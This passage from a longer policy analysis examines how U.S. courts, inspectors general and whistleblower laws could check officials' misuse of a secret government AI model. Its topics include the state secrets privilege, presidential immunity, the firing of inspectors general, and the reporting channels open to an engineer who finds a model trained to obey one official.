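The *Totten* rule probably does not cover every classified contract. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies had a dispute with the Navy over a canceled stealth aircraft. The contract was public, but the companies' defense depended on stealth secrets. The Supreme Court granted relief to neither side, so the companies could not collect more money and the Navy could not recover about $1.35 billion it had already paid them. That result was fairly even because both sides wanted money.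 It would be much worse for a company trying to stop officials from misusing its model, because the misuse would continue.

### How much should judges defer?

In all these cases the judges relied partly on the executive's opinion of what disclosure would do. *Zubaydah* quoted *Egan* on the courts' reluctance to intrude on military and national security matters. Courts have a sensible reason for this reluctance, because a foreign spy service can combine details that look harmless separately, and a judge may not know which ones it already has. A judge reading an AI test report could easily miss a sentence that would help an attacker.

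The usual objection is that officials are also judging their own conduct. Fisher quotes William Webster, a former federal judge who also ran the FBI and the CIA, as saying that judges are better qualified to balance the risks of disclosure against the interests of justice. That seems right for many questions about misuse, because a judge can understand a log showing that a model searched a senator's email, even if the judge may not understand how the model attacks a power grid.

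Congress has already told judges to be less deferential in Freedom of Information Act cases. In 1974, it amended the act over President Ford's veto, according to a brief by the Center for National Security Studies (1999) and three other groups. Ford had wanted judges to uphold a classification decision if it had any reasonable basis. Congress instead told them to decide the matter afresh and allowed them to read the documents in private. But the lawmakers who wrote the final bill also expected judges to give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn explanation. The 2008 bill that Fisher supported would have set similar rules for the state secrets privilege, but it never became law.

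### When the government prosecutes

Secrecy is a bigger problem for the government in a criminal trial. Vinson called it "unconscionable" to prosecute someone while withholding evidence that might help the defense. Some defendants took advantage of this by threatening to reveal secrets unless prosecutors dropped the charges. Congress responded in 1980 with the Classified Information Procedures Act.

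Under the Act, a defendant must give notice of any classified information he expects to disclose. The judge then holds a hearing, usually closed, to decide what he may use. Prosecutors can offer a substitute, such as a summary or an admission of the facts that the classified information would prove. The judge rejects the substitute if it would not give the defendant substantially the same ability to make his case. The attorney general can still forbid disclosure, but the judge then normally dismisses the charges.

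A judge dismissed the case against Joseph Fernandez in November 1989 because Attorney General Dick Thornburgh refused to allow the disclosure of secret information that Fernandez wanted to use in his defense. Fernandez had been the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica during the Iran-Contra affair, and Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel, charged him with lying to investigators about his role in supplying the contras. The information concerned CIA stations and programs in the region, and Fernandez wanted it partly to show that other CIA officers also knew about the supply operation and that he had little reason to lie. The judge agreed that he needed it and rejected the substitutes Walsh offered. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1990. Walsh complained that some of the secrets were already public.

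Thornburgh may have been right to protect the information. But Walsh, who could charge Fernandez without the administration's permission, still needed its cooperation to try him. An attorney general today would have even more control over a case about an AI project, because the independent counsel law expired in 1999. He could decline to bring charges, or let the case proceed and refuse to disclose the model's records if a judge ordered it.

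### Could prosecutors charge the president?

The Justice Department does not prosecute sitting presidents. *Trump v. United States* (2024) also made it much harder to prosecute them after they leave office. The case arose from President Trump's attempts to overturn the 2020 election. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a former president has absolute immunity for using powers that the Constitution gives only to the president, such as granting pardons. For other official acts he has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the charge would not endanger the "authority and functions of the Executive Branch". He has no immunity for unofficial acts.

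No court has applied these rules to an AI project, so the table below is partly guesswork.

| What the president does | Likely immunity |
|---|---|
| Tells the attorney general to use the model to choose whom to investigate | Absolute, because the Court treated investigation and prosecution as exclusively presidential powers |
| Orders the armed forces to use the model against a foreign power grid | At least presumptive, and perhaps absolute |
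| Has an intelligence agency use the model on Americans despite a law against it | Probably presumptive, because Congress shares power over surveillance |
| Has campaign staff use the model to write fundraising messages | Probably none, though ordering an agency to give them access might count as official |

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the opinion, worried that a president who feared prosecution would hesitate to make difficult decisions. Sotomayor replied in dissent that a president who ordered the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to assassinate a political rival would be immune. Roberts accused the dissenters of "fear mongering" but did not explain how such a case would end.

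Two other parts of the ruling would help a president who had captured an AI project. Judges may not consider his motives when they decide whether an act was official, although motive is part of the definition of capture. Prosecutors also generally may not use immune acts as evidence for other charges. If he ordered an agency to read his opponents' email and then gave the results to his campaign, prosecutors might be able to charge him over the second act but have trouble telling the jury about the first.

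The president's immunity from prosecution protects only him. His aides, the engineers who ran the model and the company that supplied it could still face charges unless he pardoned them. The immunity also does not stop a judge from ordering officials to shut a program down.

### When the government lost

Courts have sometimes rejected the government's claims about secrecy and security. The most famous case is *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold warned the justices of a "grave and immediate danger" to the country. About two weeks after the government first sued, the justices ruled against it six to three. In a 1989 newspaper article that Fisher quotes, Griswold conceded that he knew of no sign that publishing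 the papers had endangered the country.

A year after the Pentagon Papers decision, the Court ruled against warrantless wiretaps in domestic security cases. The government had listened to a man accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan. It argued that such matters were too subtle and complex for judges, according to the Center for National Security Studies brief. The justices required a warrant anyway, but did not decide what surveillance the president could order against foreign powers. The government then dropped the charges to avoid showing the defendant what it had recorded.

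These rulings would help someone fighting a secret AI project, but in both cases the challengers already knew the important facts. The newspapers had the documents, and prosecutors had admitted to the wiretaps. The courts refused to help the government suppress information people already had or convict a man without a fair trial. Zubaydah, by contrast, wanted an order forcing the government to confirm a secret it still denied.

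Officials who wanted to avoid a similar defeat could keep what the model learned out of court. The government has to notify people before it uses evidence from certain surveillance against them at trial, and Alito relied on this requirement in *Clapper* to argue that the courts could still review the 2008 law. But the Justice Department did not start giving defendants that notice until later in 2013. A president who wanted a rival's plans for political advantage would not need a trial, so the notice requirement would not apply.

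### Who could bring a better case?

If the government ordered an AI company to provide a model, the company would have a much better chance in court than the opposition lawyer, because it would know about the order and have its own records to prove the injury. In 1952, the steel companies got the Supreme Court to end President Truman's seizure of their mills about eight weeks after it began. Anthropic also went to court in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

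But the courts can hear a company's case in secret. Yahoo challenged surveillance orders before the special surveillance courts, which accepted that it had standing but ruled against it in 2008. The government had threatened fines of $250,000 a day, and the public did not learn until 2013 that Yahoo was the company involved. In form C, where a company cooperates voluntarily, it would have no order to challenge and little reason to sue an important customer.

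A dismissed engineer would have an obvious injury. If she worked for the government and had lost her clearance, the *Lee* decision would probably block her claim, and the state secrets privilege could block other claims. In 2005 an appeals court dismissed a race discrimination suit by Jeffrey Sterling, a CIA officer, because a trial would have exposed secrets. An engineer fired by a private company in form C might be able to prove her case with unclassified emails. The government could still intervene in her suit to claim the privilege, as it did when Zubaydah sought evidence from the CIA's contractors.

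Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over an injury to Congress as a whole, but a chamber can authorize a suit to enforce a subpoena. From January 2027, Democrats will be able to authorize such a suit in either chamber. The case could take years, as the dispute over Don McGahn's testimony did, but a company might be more willing than a White House aide to comply with the subpoena.

In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked the company for help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was ready to hand them over, and the Ford administration sued to stop it. The D.C. Circuit refused to give either the House or the administration complete control over the records. It told them to negotiate, and in 1977 it set out a procedure for congressional staff to inspect a sample of unedited memos, with a judge to settle disputes. A House committee could seek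 a similar arrangement for the access logs of an AI model.

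## Can inspectors general investigate a president's secret project?

An inspector general works inside an agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. If officials were misusing a secret AI model, an inspector general would be the obvious person to read the logs, because judges and congressional committees are outside the executive branch and would have to get the logs from it. But some agency heads can stop an inspector general on national security grounds, and the president can fire one.

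### What the 1978 Act allows

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, partly in response to Watergate. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) counts more than 70 federal inspectors general. The president nominates 36 of them, subject to Senate confirmation, and must by law choose them for integrity and ability.

The Act gives inspectors general a right to their agency's records. The agency's head generally may not stop them from starting or finishing an investigation or issuing a subpoena. They can subpoena documents from companies and other outsiders. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, the Pentagon's inspector general can also subpoena testimony, but not from federal employees, and must tell the attorney general seven days beforehand. A contractor's engineer might therefore have to testify about a secret model, while the officials using it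 could decline.

In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refused an interview with the inspector general's investigators. He had posted details of imminent air strikes in Yemen in a Signal group chat to which a colleague had mistakenly added a journalist. Hegseth also handed over only a few of his messages, so the investigators relied partly on the transcript in *The Atlantic*. Their report that December still found that he had broken Pentagon rules and could have endangered American pilots.

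Inspectors general can make recommendations to an agency but cannot order it to act. Every six months, they summarize their work in a report to the agency's head. The head has 30 days to send the report to Congress and may not edit it, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). For a report on a particularly serious problem, the limit is seven days.

### When an agency head can stop an inquiry

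The defense secretary can halt an audit or investigation that needs access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. A secret AI project would almost certainly fall into one of these categories. The secretary only has to determine that the halt is necessary "to preserve the national security interests of the United States".

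The director of national intelligence has a similar power over the intelligence community's inspector general but must find that "vital" interests are at stake, according to the Legal Information Institute's *50 U.S. Code § 3033* (2019). The CIA director must meet the same standard under the U.S. Code. The attorney general and the secretaries of the treasury and homeland security can also halt inquiries. In January 1998 Attorney General Janet Reno used her power to delay an inspector general's report on alleged links between the contras and cocaine dealers, because she feared it would harm a criminal investigation. The report came out that July.

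An agency head cannot halt an inquiry without Congress hearing about it. At the Pentagon, the inspector general has 30 days to tell the armed services committees and the main oversight committees, and the secretary then has another 30 days to explain the decision. Congress could therefore wait two months for a reason, and the Act lets nobody overrule the secretary. But the committees would know there was something to investigate, and they could issue their own subpoenas. Hiding a project from the inspector general would keep it secret more effectively than halting an inquiry.

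### Who covers which project?

The table shows who would be responsible for investigating officials' use of a secret model.

| Where officials use the model | Inspector general | Who can halt the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon laboratory | Defense Department | Defense secretary |
| CIA | CIA | CIA director |
| Office of the director of national intelligence | Intelligence community | Director of national intelligence |
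| FBI | Justice Department | Attorney general |
| Energy Department laboratory | Energy Department | Nobody, under the Act |
| White House office | None | There would be no inquiry to halt |

In form A, where the government runs the laboratory, oversight therefore depends heavily on which agency is in charge. The secretary of energy could not lawfully stop the department's inspector general from investigating an Energy Department project, and such a project would also be one of the hardest to hide from Congress.

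In form B, the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract is responsible for investigating the project. If the Pentagon hired a company to adapt a model, the Pentagon's inspector general could subpoena the company's records and question its engineers.

Form C is harder to investigate because inspectors general oversee agencies, not companies. If a Pentagon office informally used a company's model, the Pentagon's inspector general could investigate the office and probably subpoena the company's records of what the office did. But there might be no contract or payment to prompt an audit, so the inquiry would probably have to start with a tip.

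No inspector general covers the White House staff. The Intelligence Oversight Board, whose lawyer approved the National Security Council's work for the contras in 1985, reports to the president. An agency's inspector general could still investigate part of a White House project if the agency lent it people, computers or data. The Pentagon paid Oliver North's salary, so its inspector general could arguably have investigated him, but it could not have investigated his boss at the White House, Robert McFarlane.

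### Two secret programs after 2001

The review of the CIA's interrogation program is a good example of an inspector general gaining access to a secret operation. John Helgerson, the agency's inspector general, began it in January 2003 after CIA officials told him about a prisoner's death and the use of unauthorized methods. His staff read the agency's cables and watched its videotapes, which CIA officers destroyed in 2005. His May 2004 report found that interrogators had threatened one prisoner with a handgun and a power drill and had waterboarded another prisoner 183 times. It also found that their waterboarding differed from the method the Justice Department had approved.

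The CIA's director, George Tenet, suspended the harshest techniques the next month while lawyers reviewed them. The agency later resumed some of them, and the public did not see much of the report until 2009. Helgerson did not end the program, but he established what had happened while the evidence still existed. He could do this because insiders came to him and Tenet did not use his power to block the investigation.

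President Bush's warrantless surveillance program received much less internal scrutiny. The National Security Agency's inspector general did not learn of it until August 2002, about ten months after it began. In January 2006, after the *New York Times* had exposed the program, the Justice Department's internal ethics office opened an inquiry into the lawyers who had approved it. Bush refused to grant its investigators the clearances they needed to read the files, and the office closed its inquiry that spring.

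The ethics office was not an inspector general, but the same method could work against one. Bush stopped the inquiry without having to declare it harmful or explain himself to a committee. He changed his mind in November 2007, and the office resumed its work. In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the program. They published a joint summary in July 2009, more than two years after the program ended.

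A delay like that could ruin an inquiry into an AI project. The most important evidence would be logs of who gave the model which instructions, and the people running the project could set the system to delete those logs after a few weeks.

### Firing an inspector general

The 1978 Act let the president fire the inspectors general he appoints, as long as he told Congress why. Since 2008 he has had to give Congress his reasons at least 30 days beforehand. On 3 April 2020 President Trump notified Congress that he would remove Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, and he immediately put Atkinson on leave. Atkinson had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint over Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, and the complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

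Trump removed or replaced two permanent and two acting inspectors general within two months that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*. For the permanent ones, he told Congress only that he no longer had confidence in them. At least one federal court had already accepted that as a sufficient reason.

In December 2022 Congress tightened the rules for removing and replacing inspectors general. The president can still fire one for a bad reason, but he must now give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" in writing (law quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). He must also normally give 15 days' notice before putting an inspector general on leave, and he has less choice over who may fill the post temporarily.

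On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed most of the inspectors general in the Cabinet departments without giving the notice or reasons the law required. They received a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings. Grassley and Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump about reported firings at 18 offices and asked for those reasons.

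Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch of the Pentagon. The Justice Department argued that the law lets the president remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions", because the notice rule is in a separate sentence, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to order their reinstatement. She reasoned that he could then give proper notice and remove them again after 30 days, so losing those days was not the irreparable harm that such an order requires. She did not issue a final judgment on whether the firings were legal. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for the next round of motions.

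Thirty days could matter a great deal to Congress, even if it may not help an official who has already lost the job. An inspector general who had just found that a model was reading senators' email would have a month to brief the intelligence committees and preserve the evidence. An inspector general fired by email would have lost access to that evidence before anyone in Congress knew about the discovery.

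### Could Congress protect them better?

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court made stronger protection against removal much harder to defend. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law let presidents remove its members only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Court ruled six to three that this restriction was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove the officials who use it for him. The dissenters replied that the Constitution's text does not address removal and that the ruling left the status of many other officials unclear.

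The notice rule for inspectors general is different and may well survive, since it lets the president fire them for any reason he is willing to state. But a law that let him remove them only for misconduct would probably fail, at least for those he appoints with the Senate's consent. Hampton Dellinger ran the Office of Special Counsel, a watchdog agency that protects whistleblowers, and could be removed only for cause. In 2025, an appeals court nevertheless let Trump remove him while his lawsuit continued, according to WBHM's *Trump administration can remove head of federal watchdog agency, appeals court rules*.

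The Court did leave one possible exception. Its older decisions let Congress protect some "inferior officers", who have limited duties and a supervisor below the president. The justices relied on this idea in 1988 to uphold the independent counsel law, under which Lawrence Walsh investigated Iran-Contra. Inspectors general might qualify, because the Act places them under the general supervision of their agency's head.

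Eric Soskin, the Transportation Department's inspector general until Trump fired him in January 2025, filed a brief supporting the president against Soskin's former colleagues. Soskin (2025), in *Storch et al. v. Hegseth et al. Amicus Brief*, argues that the agency head's supervision of inspectors general is only "nominal", so they are senior officers who answer directly to the president. If he is right, their independence from their agencies makes them easier for a president to remove.

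Soskin's larger argument is that the president should be responsible for what inspectors general do. They use government power when they issue subpoenas and refer people for prosecution, and voters can remove a president but not an inspector general. Soskin thinks their independence properly rests on a tradition "founded in presidential respect rather than in law", under which new presidents leave them in office.

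This is a good reason to let a president fire an incompetent or abusive inspector general, but a much weaker reason to let him do so without explanation, because voters cannot hold him responsible for something they don't know about. If a president had captured an AI project, the inspector general would also be answering to the main suspect. And a tradition protects nobody once a president abandons it, as Soskin's own dismissal shows. A month's notice and an honest letter seem a small burden on the president.

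### The offices in late 2026

Trump had removed 22 inspectors general by January 2026, and more than half of the posts were vacant, according to the Partnership for Public Service. Some dismissals followed unwelcome findings. In February 2025, for example, he fired the inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID a day after the office criticized his dismantling of the agency.

The Partnership objects that Trump has chosen some replacement inspectors general with political ties to him and that the administration has placed other political appointees inside their offices. On 17 September 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* that the Commerce Department had had an acting inspector general for longer than the law allows. GAO reported a similar violation at the Education Department the same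 day.

By the end of May 2026, Cabinet departments' inspector general offices also had 19 percent fewer staff, on average, than in December 2024. Between October 2025 and March 2026, these offices issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports, on average, than in a typical half-year from 2020 to 2024. Most of that work concerns ordinary waste and fraud, so these figures are weak evidence about oversight of secret programs. But the Partnership points out that investigations are mostly discretionary, and an understaffed office will tend to drop discretionary work first.

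The White House budget office also withheld fiscal 2026 money from the council that trains inspectors general and runs their shared website, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. Congress has rejected many of the administration's proposed cuts to agencies, Government Executive (2026) reports, but an administration can still shrink an office by leaving jobs unfilled.

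Some of the latest proposed cuts would directly hurt an AI inquiry. The budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut 85 employees from the office of the Homeland Security Department's inspector general and end its outside contracts for cybersecurity testing and digital forensics, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. An investigator would need similar skills to find out who had used a secret model and for what.

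Lawfare (2025) argued just after the January firings that inspectors general depend less on legal protection than on whether Congress defends them. The Republican Congress mostly did not defend them. From January 2027 a Democratic Senate can refuse to confirm partisan nominees, but it cannot make the president nominate better ones, and rejecting a nominee may only prolong a vacancy.

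## How can an insider lawfully report wrongdoing in a secret program?

Inspectors general often need a tip from someone inside a program, as John Helgerson did before he investigated the CIA's interrogations. Since 1998, intelligence employees have had a legal way to send a complaint to Congress through an inspector general. A complaint can reach Congress within weeks if the agency's leaders cooperate. If the complaint is about those leaders or the president, they have several ways to delay it.

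### One complaint, step by step

Suppose an engineer at the National Security Agency finds that her colleagues are training a secret model to obey one White House official, even when his orders are illegal. Such obedience to one person or office is called a singular loyalty. The engineer wants Congress to know.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 covers employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies, according to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024). A complaint under the act must raise an "urgent concern". This can be a serious abuse, violation of law or other flagrant problem in an intelligence activity. It can also be a false statement to Congress, the deliberate withholding of an important fact from Congress, or a reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern.

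A difference of opinion about public policy doesn't count, and her superiors could say that who controls the model is a policy choice, since apparently no federal law forbids training a model to obey one person. She would do better to report a specific test in which the model searched a senator's email on the official's orders. If the agency had told the intelligence committees that the model refuses illegal orders, the test would also be evidence of a false statement to Congress.

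She can take the complaint to her agency's inspector general, who has seven days to pass it to the Pentagon's inspector general, who then has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, it goes to the head of the agency, who has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. Congress should have it within about four weeks. The agency head decides for himself whether he has a conflict of interest. If he decides that he does, he must return the complaint, and in her case the defense secretary would forward it instead.

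If the inspector general finds the complaint not credible, fails to forward it or forwards it inaccurately, the insider can go to the committees herself. She must first notify the agency head, through the inspector general, and follow the agency head's instructions for protecting classified information. The 1998 Act set no deadline for giving those instructions, and no court can review how officials handle the complaint. In the meantime, she can tell any committee member or staffer that she has filed a complaint and when. She can't disclose its contents, but they can start asking for it.

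### The Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 an intelligence employee reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a 25 July phone call to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent within the 14 days the law allows.

Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, then had seven days to send the complaint to Congress. Instead, he asked the White House counsel's office for advice. According to Maguire, the office replied that much of the complaint was subject to executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep his communications confidential. On 3 September the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president does not belong to the intelligence community and his call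 was not an intelligence activity.

Atkinson disagreed and told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, as the law requires when an inspector general and the director cannot resolve a dispute. Maguire sent it to Congress on 25 September, after the White House had released a record of the call. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him early the next year.

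Congress got the complaint after about six weeks, mostly because Atkinson persisted. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general "sole authority" to decide what counts as an urgent concern. It later let the intelligence community's inspector general handle matters outside the director's responsibility. But a complaint must still concern an intelligence activity, and neither change stops a president from claiming executive privilege. If the White House official in the example used the model to plan an election campaign, government lawyers could argue that this had nothing to do with intelligence, as they did about the 2019 complaint.

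In April 2026, six years after Trump fired Atkinson, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, asked the Justice Department to investigate both Atkinson and the whistleblower. The documents she released contained no direct evidence of a crime, according to CBS News' *Gabbard sends criminal referrals to DOJ for whistleblower and watchdog*. *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump's 2019 impeachment* (Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked which laws the two might have broken, she said she was leaving that to the lawyers. Prosecutors had apparently charged neither of them by late 2026. The referral could still discourage other employees from reporting wrongdoing, because even an investigation that ends without charges can mean large legal bills.

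### The complaint about Gabbard

An intelligence employee filed a complaint against Gabbard on 21 May 2025. It alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. The report apparently concerned an intercepted conversation between two foreigners about Iran and Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, according to Salon's *Tulsi Gabbard’s conflict of interest — and hypocrisy* (2026). Gabbard denied wrongdoing.

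In June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but at first said she could not tell whether they were credible. On 9 June, after receiving more information, she found the first allegation not credible but said she still could not assess the second. The employee still had the right to go to Congress and chose to do so, but needed instructions from Gabbard's office on how to deliver the complaint securely. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that the inspector general's office asked for those instructions at least monthly.

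The instructions came on 30 January 2026. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* reports how Christopher Fox, the new inspector general and a former aide to Gabbard, explained the delay to Congress. He cited a 43-day government shutdown, staff changes and the difficulty of classifying the material. Gabbard's top lawyer could not read the complaint until 1 December. Three days later Gabbard said nobody had told her that the instructions were pending. The White House counsel then reviewed the complaint for executive privilege.

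Fox began showing the complaint to the Gang of Eight on 2 February, the day the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that it existed. They had to return it after reading it. Fox wrote that he would probably not have considered it an urgent concern. The House committee's Republican chairman agreed that it was not credible, while Jim Himes, its senior Democrat, said he still had concerns about the complaint's contents and the delay.

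The employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, also offered to brief lawmakers. The office of Gabbard's general counsel, which the complaint also accused, warned him that he or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified information, according to the Associated Press' *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026).

Gabbard may have done nothing wrong, since a career official rejected the main allegation within weeks. But the shutdown accounts for only 43 of the 235 days between Johnson's second memo and the instructions. Gabbard's office could delay a complaint about Gabbard without formally refusing to send it. The NSA engineer would face the same problem if her agency's director supported the project. An eight-month delay would probably give the agency enough time to finish training the model and start using it.

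### Do employees need permission to tell Congress?

In a 1996 memorandum to the CIA, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that Congress could not give lower-ranking federal employees a right to pass national security information to its members without official authorization. It reasoned that the president must have the final say over who receives such information because he is commander in chief, heads the executive branch and represents the country abroad. By that reasoning, a 1912 law that protects federal employees' right to give information to Congress would be unconstitutional where it applies to secrets.

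Fisher (2004), in *The Politics of Executive Privilege*, disputes each reason. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief partly to keep soldiers under civilian control, and Fisher finds no evidence that the title was meant to stop members of Congress from learning of wrongdoing. Congress also creates the agencies and has long given some officials duties that a president may not interfere with. In 1854 the attorney general told department heads that Congress could "at all times call on them for information". The claim that the president alone speaks for the country abroad comes from an 1800 speech in Congress by John Marshall, the future chief justice. Fisher points out that Marshall was defending a president for carrying out a treaty, not for defying a law.

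Fisher's history is good evidence that Congress can demand information from agencies. It is less clear that a junior employee should decide alone which secrets a member of Congress receives. The department reasonably worries about leaks, since Congress has 535 voting members and few have secure offices. But sending complaints only to the intelligence committees, which handle secrets every day, addresses most of that worry.

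Congress chose that compromise in 1998. It also declared in the Act that Congress has a "need to know" about alleged wrongdoing in the executive branch. But the Act makes employees follow the agency head's instructions, so in practice they may need his cooperation. The Supreme Court avoided the constitutional question in *Garfinkel* and has not settled it since.

### Protection against reprisals

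Despite its name, the 1998 Act did not protect whistleblowers from punishment. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19) introduced the first specific protections in October 2012. It barred agencies from firing or demoting intelligence employees, or revoking their clearances, for reporting wrongdoing through approved channels. Congress put these protections into law in 2014, extended similar ones to contractors in 2018, and banned threats of reprisal in 2022.

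If the engineer's superiors demoted her after her complaint, the agency's inspector general would investigate. Under PPD-19, the agency's head must "carefully consider" the inspector general's recommendations but can reject them. She could then ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general, led by the inspector general of the intelligence community, who can decline to convene it. If the panel meets, it has 180 days to finish its review, and the agency can reject its recommendations too.

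GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2020) found that the average time to finish an investigation ranged from 113 to 410 days across six intelligence inspectors general. These averages cover all kinds of complaints, so reprisal cases might be quicker or slower.

An employee who loses her clearance has less protection. The 2014 law lets her keep her government job during an appeal "to the extent practicable", but the agency can win by showing that it would probably have revoked the clearance anyway. The law also gives her no right to sue, and even if it did, courts following *Egan* would be reluctant to review the decision.

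The law also gives whistleblowers' anonymity only limited protection. An inspector general normally may not reveal who complained, but that rule does not apply to a member of Congress or a journalist who learns the name.

### The same engineer in three jobs

The engineer's options depend on who employs her. If she is a federal employee in an intelligence agency, she can use the 1998 Act. If she works at an Energy Department laboratory or an ordinary Pentagon research office, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 would usually apply instead. She could then take classified evidence to the department's inspector general and challenge most reprisals before the Merit Systems Protection Board and then in court, but she could not challenge the loss of her clearance this way.

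But the president can designate a unit as one that mainly conducts foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under the U.S. Code (2021), employees of such a unit use the 1998 procedure and lose the 1989 Act's protections. A president who wanted to keep a project's staff out of court could therefore try to designate the project as an intelligence unit. The designation must accurately describe the project's main function, and the president must make it before the reprisal.

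White House offices have no inspector general. If an intelligence agency is running the model, an insider who works in one of those offices could still go to the intelligence community's inspector general, who can accept complaints from anyone.

In form B, where she is a contractor with a clearance, she could use the same procedure to reach Congress, but her protection is less certain. PPD-19 does not mention contractors, though ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures* says they can also ask for the outside review. The rule about keeping a job during an appeal covers government employment, so it may not help her. If she lost her clearance, her company could truthfully say it had no work she was allowed to do.

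She would be better protected if the company's contract is with a part of the Pentagon outside the intelligence agencies. A separate law protects employees of defense contractors who report abuses to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and it lets them take a reprisal claim to a jury. It does not authorize them to reveal classified information to people who aren't allowed to receive it, so she would still have to take the test results to someone cleared to see them.

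In form C, where a company cooperates informally, an insider may have no clearance and may never have handled a classified document. If so, she could call a senator's office and describe what she had seen without first asking an agency for instructions. But the intelligence whistleblower laws would not protect her job, and the company may have had her sign a confidentiality agreement.

### Laws for AI company employees

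In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while these employees feared risks that were not yet illegal. The engineer has the same problem if she has only seen a model being trained to obey one man.

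The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025, would help fill this gap. It would bar AI companies from retaliating against current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses or "AI violations", according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A violation could include a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, even if the danger broke no law.

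The engineer could argue that a model loyal to one official was such a danger. Her company might reply that it was following the government's view of national security. The law would protect her best if it clearly covered reports of singular loyalty and let her make them to Congress, since a report to an executive agency might reach the official she was complaining about.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November and will expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it by then, though its supporters can reintroduce it. A draft House bill that Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte released in June also includes whistleblower protections. But it would block for three years state laws on developing AI models, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan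 AI proposal*.

California's AI whistleblower law took effect in January 2026. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who could use it. The law's main protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models might not qualify. These protections mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. An engineer who reported that her company was helping a president's office might therefore have to show that the office was breaking the law.

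Other state laws may be more useful to her. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a crime. New York's also covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Neither law is well suited to reporting a model that has not yet done any harm.

### Going to the press

An engineer with a clearance whose complaint had been stuck for eight months would risk prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917 if she took it to a reporter. Under the Act's most commonly used provisions, anyone who willfully gives national defense information to a person not entitled to receive it can go to prison for up to ten years on each count. For information of this kind, prosecutors must show that she had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country, but not that she meant to do either. The Act has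 no exception for exposing wrongdoing, and judges have generally not let defendants argue that the public needed to know.

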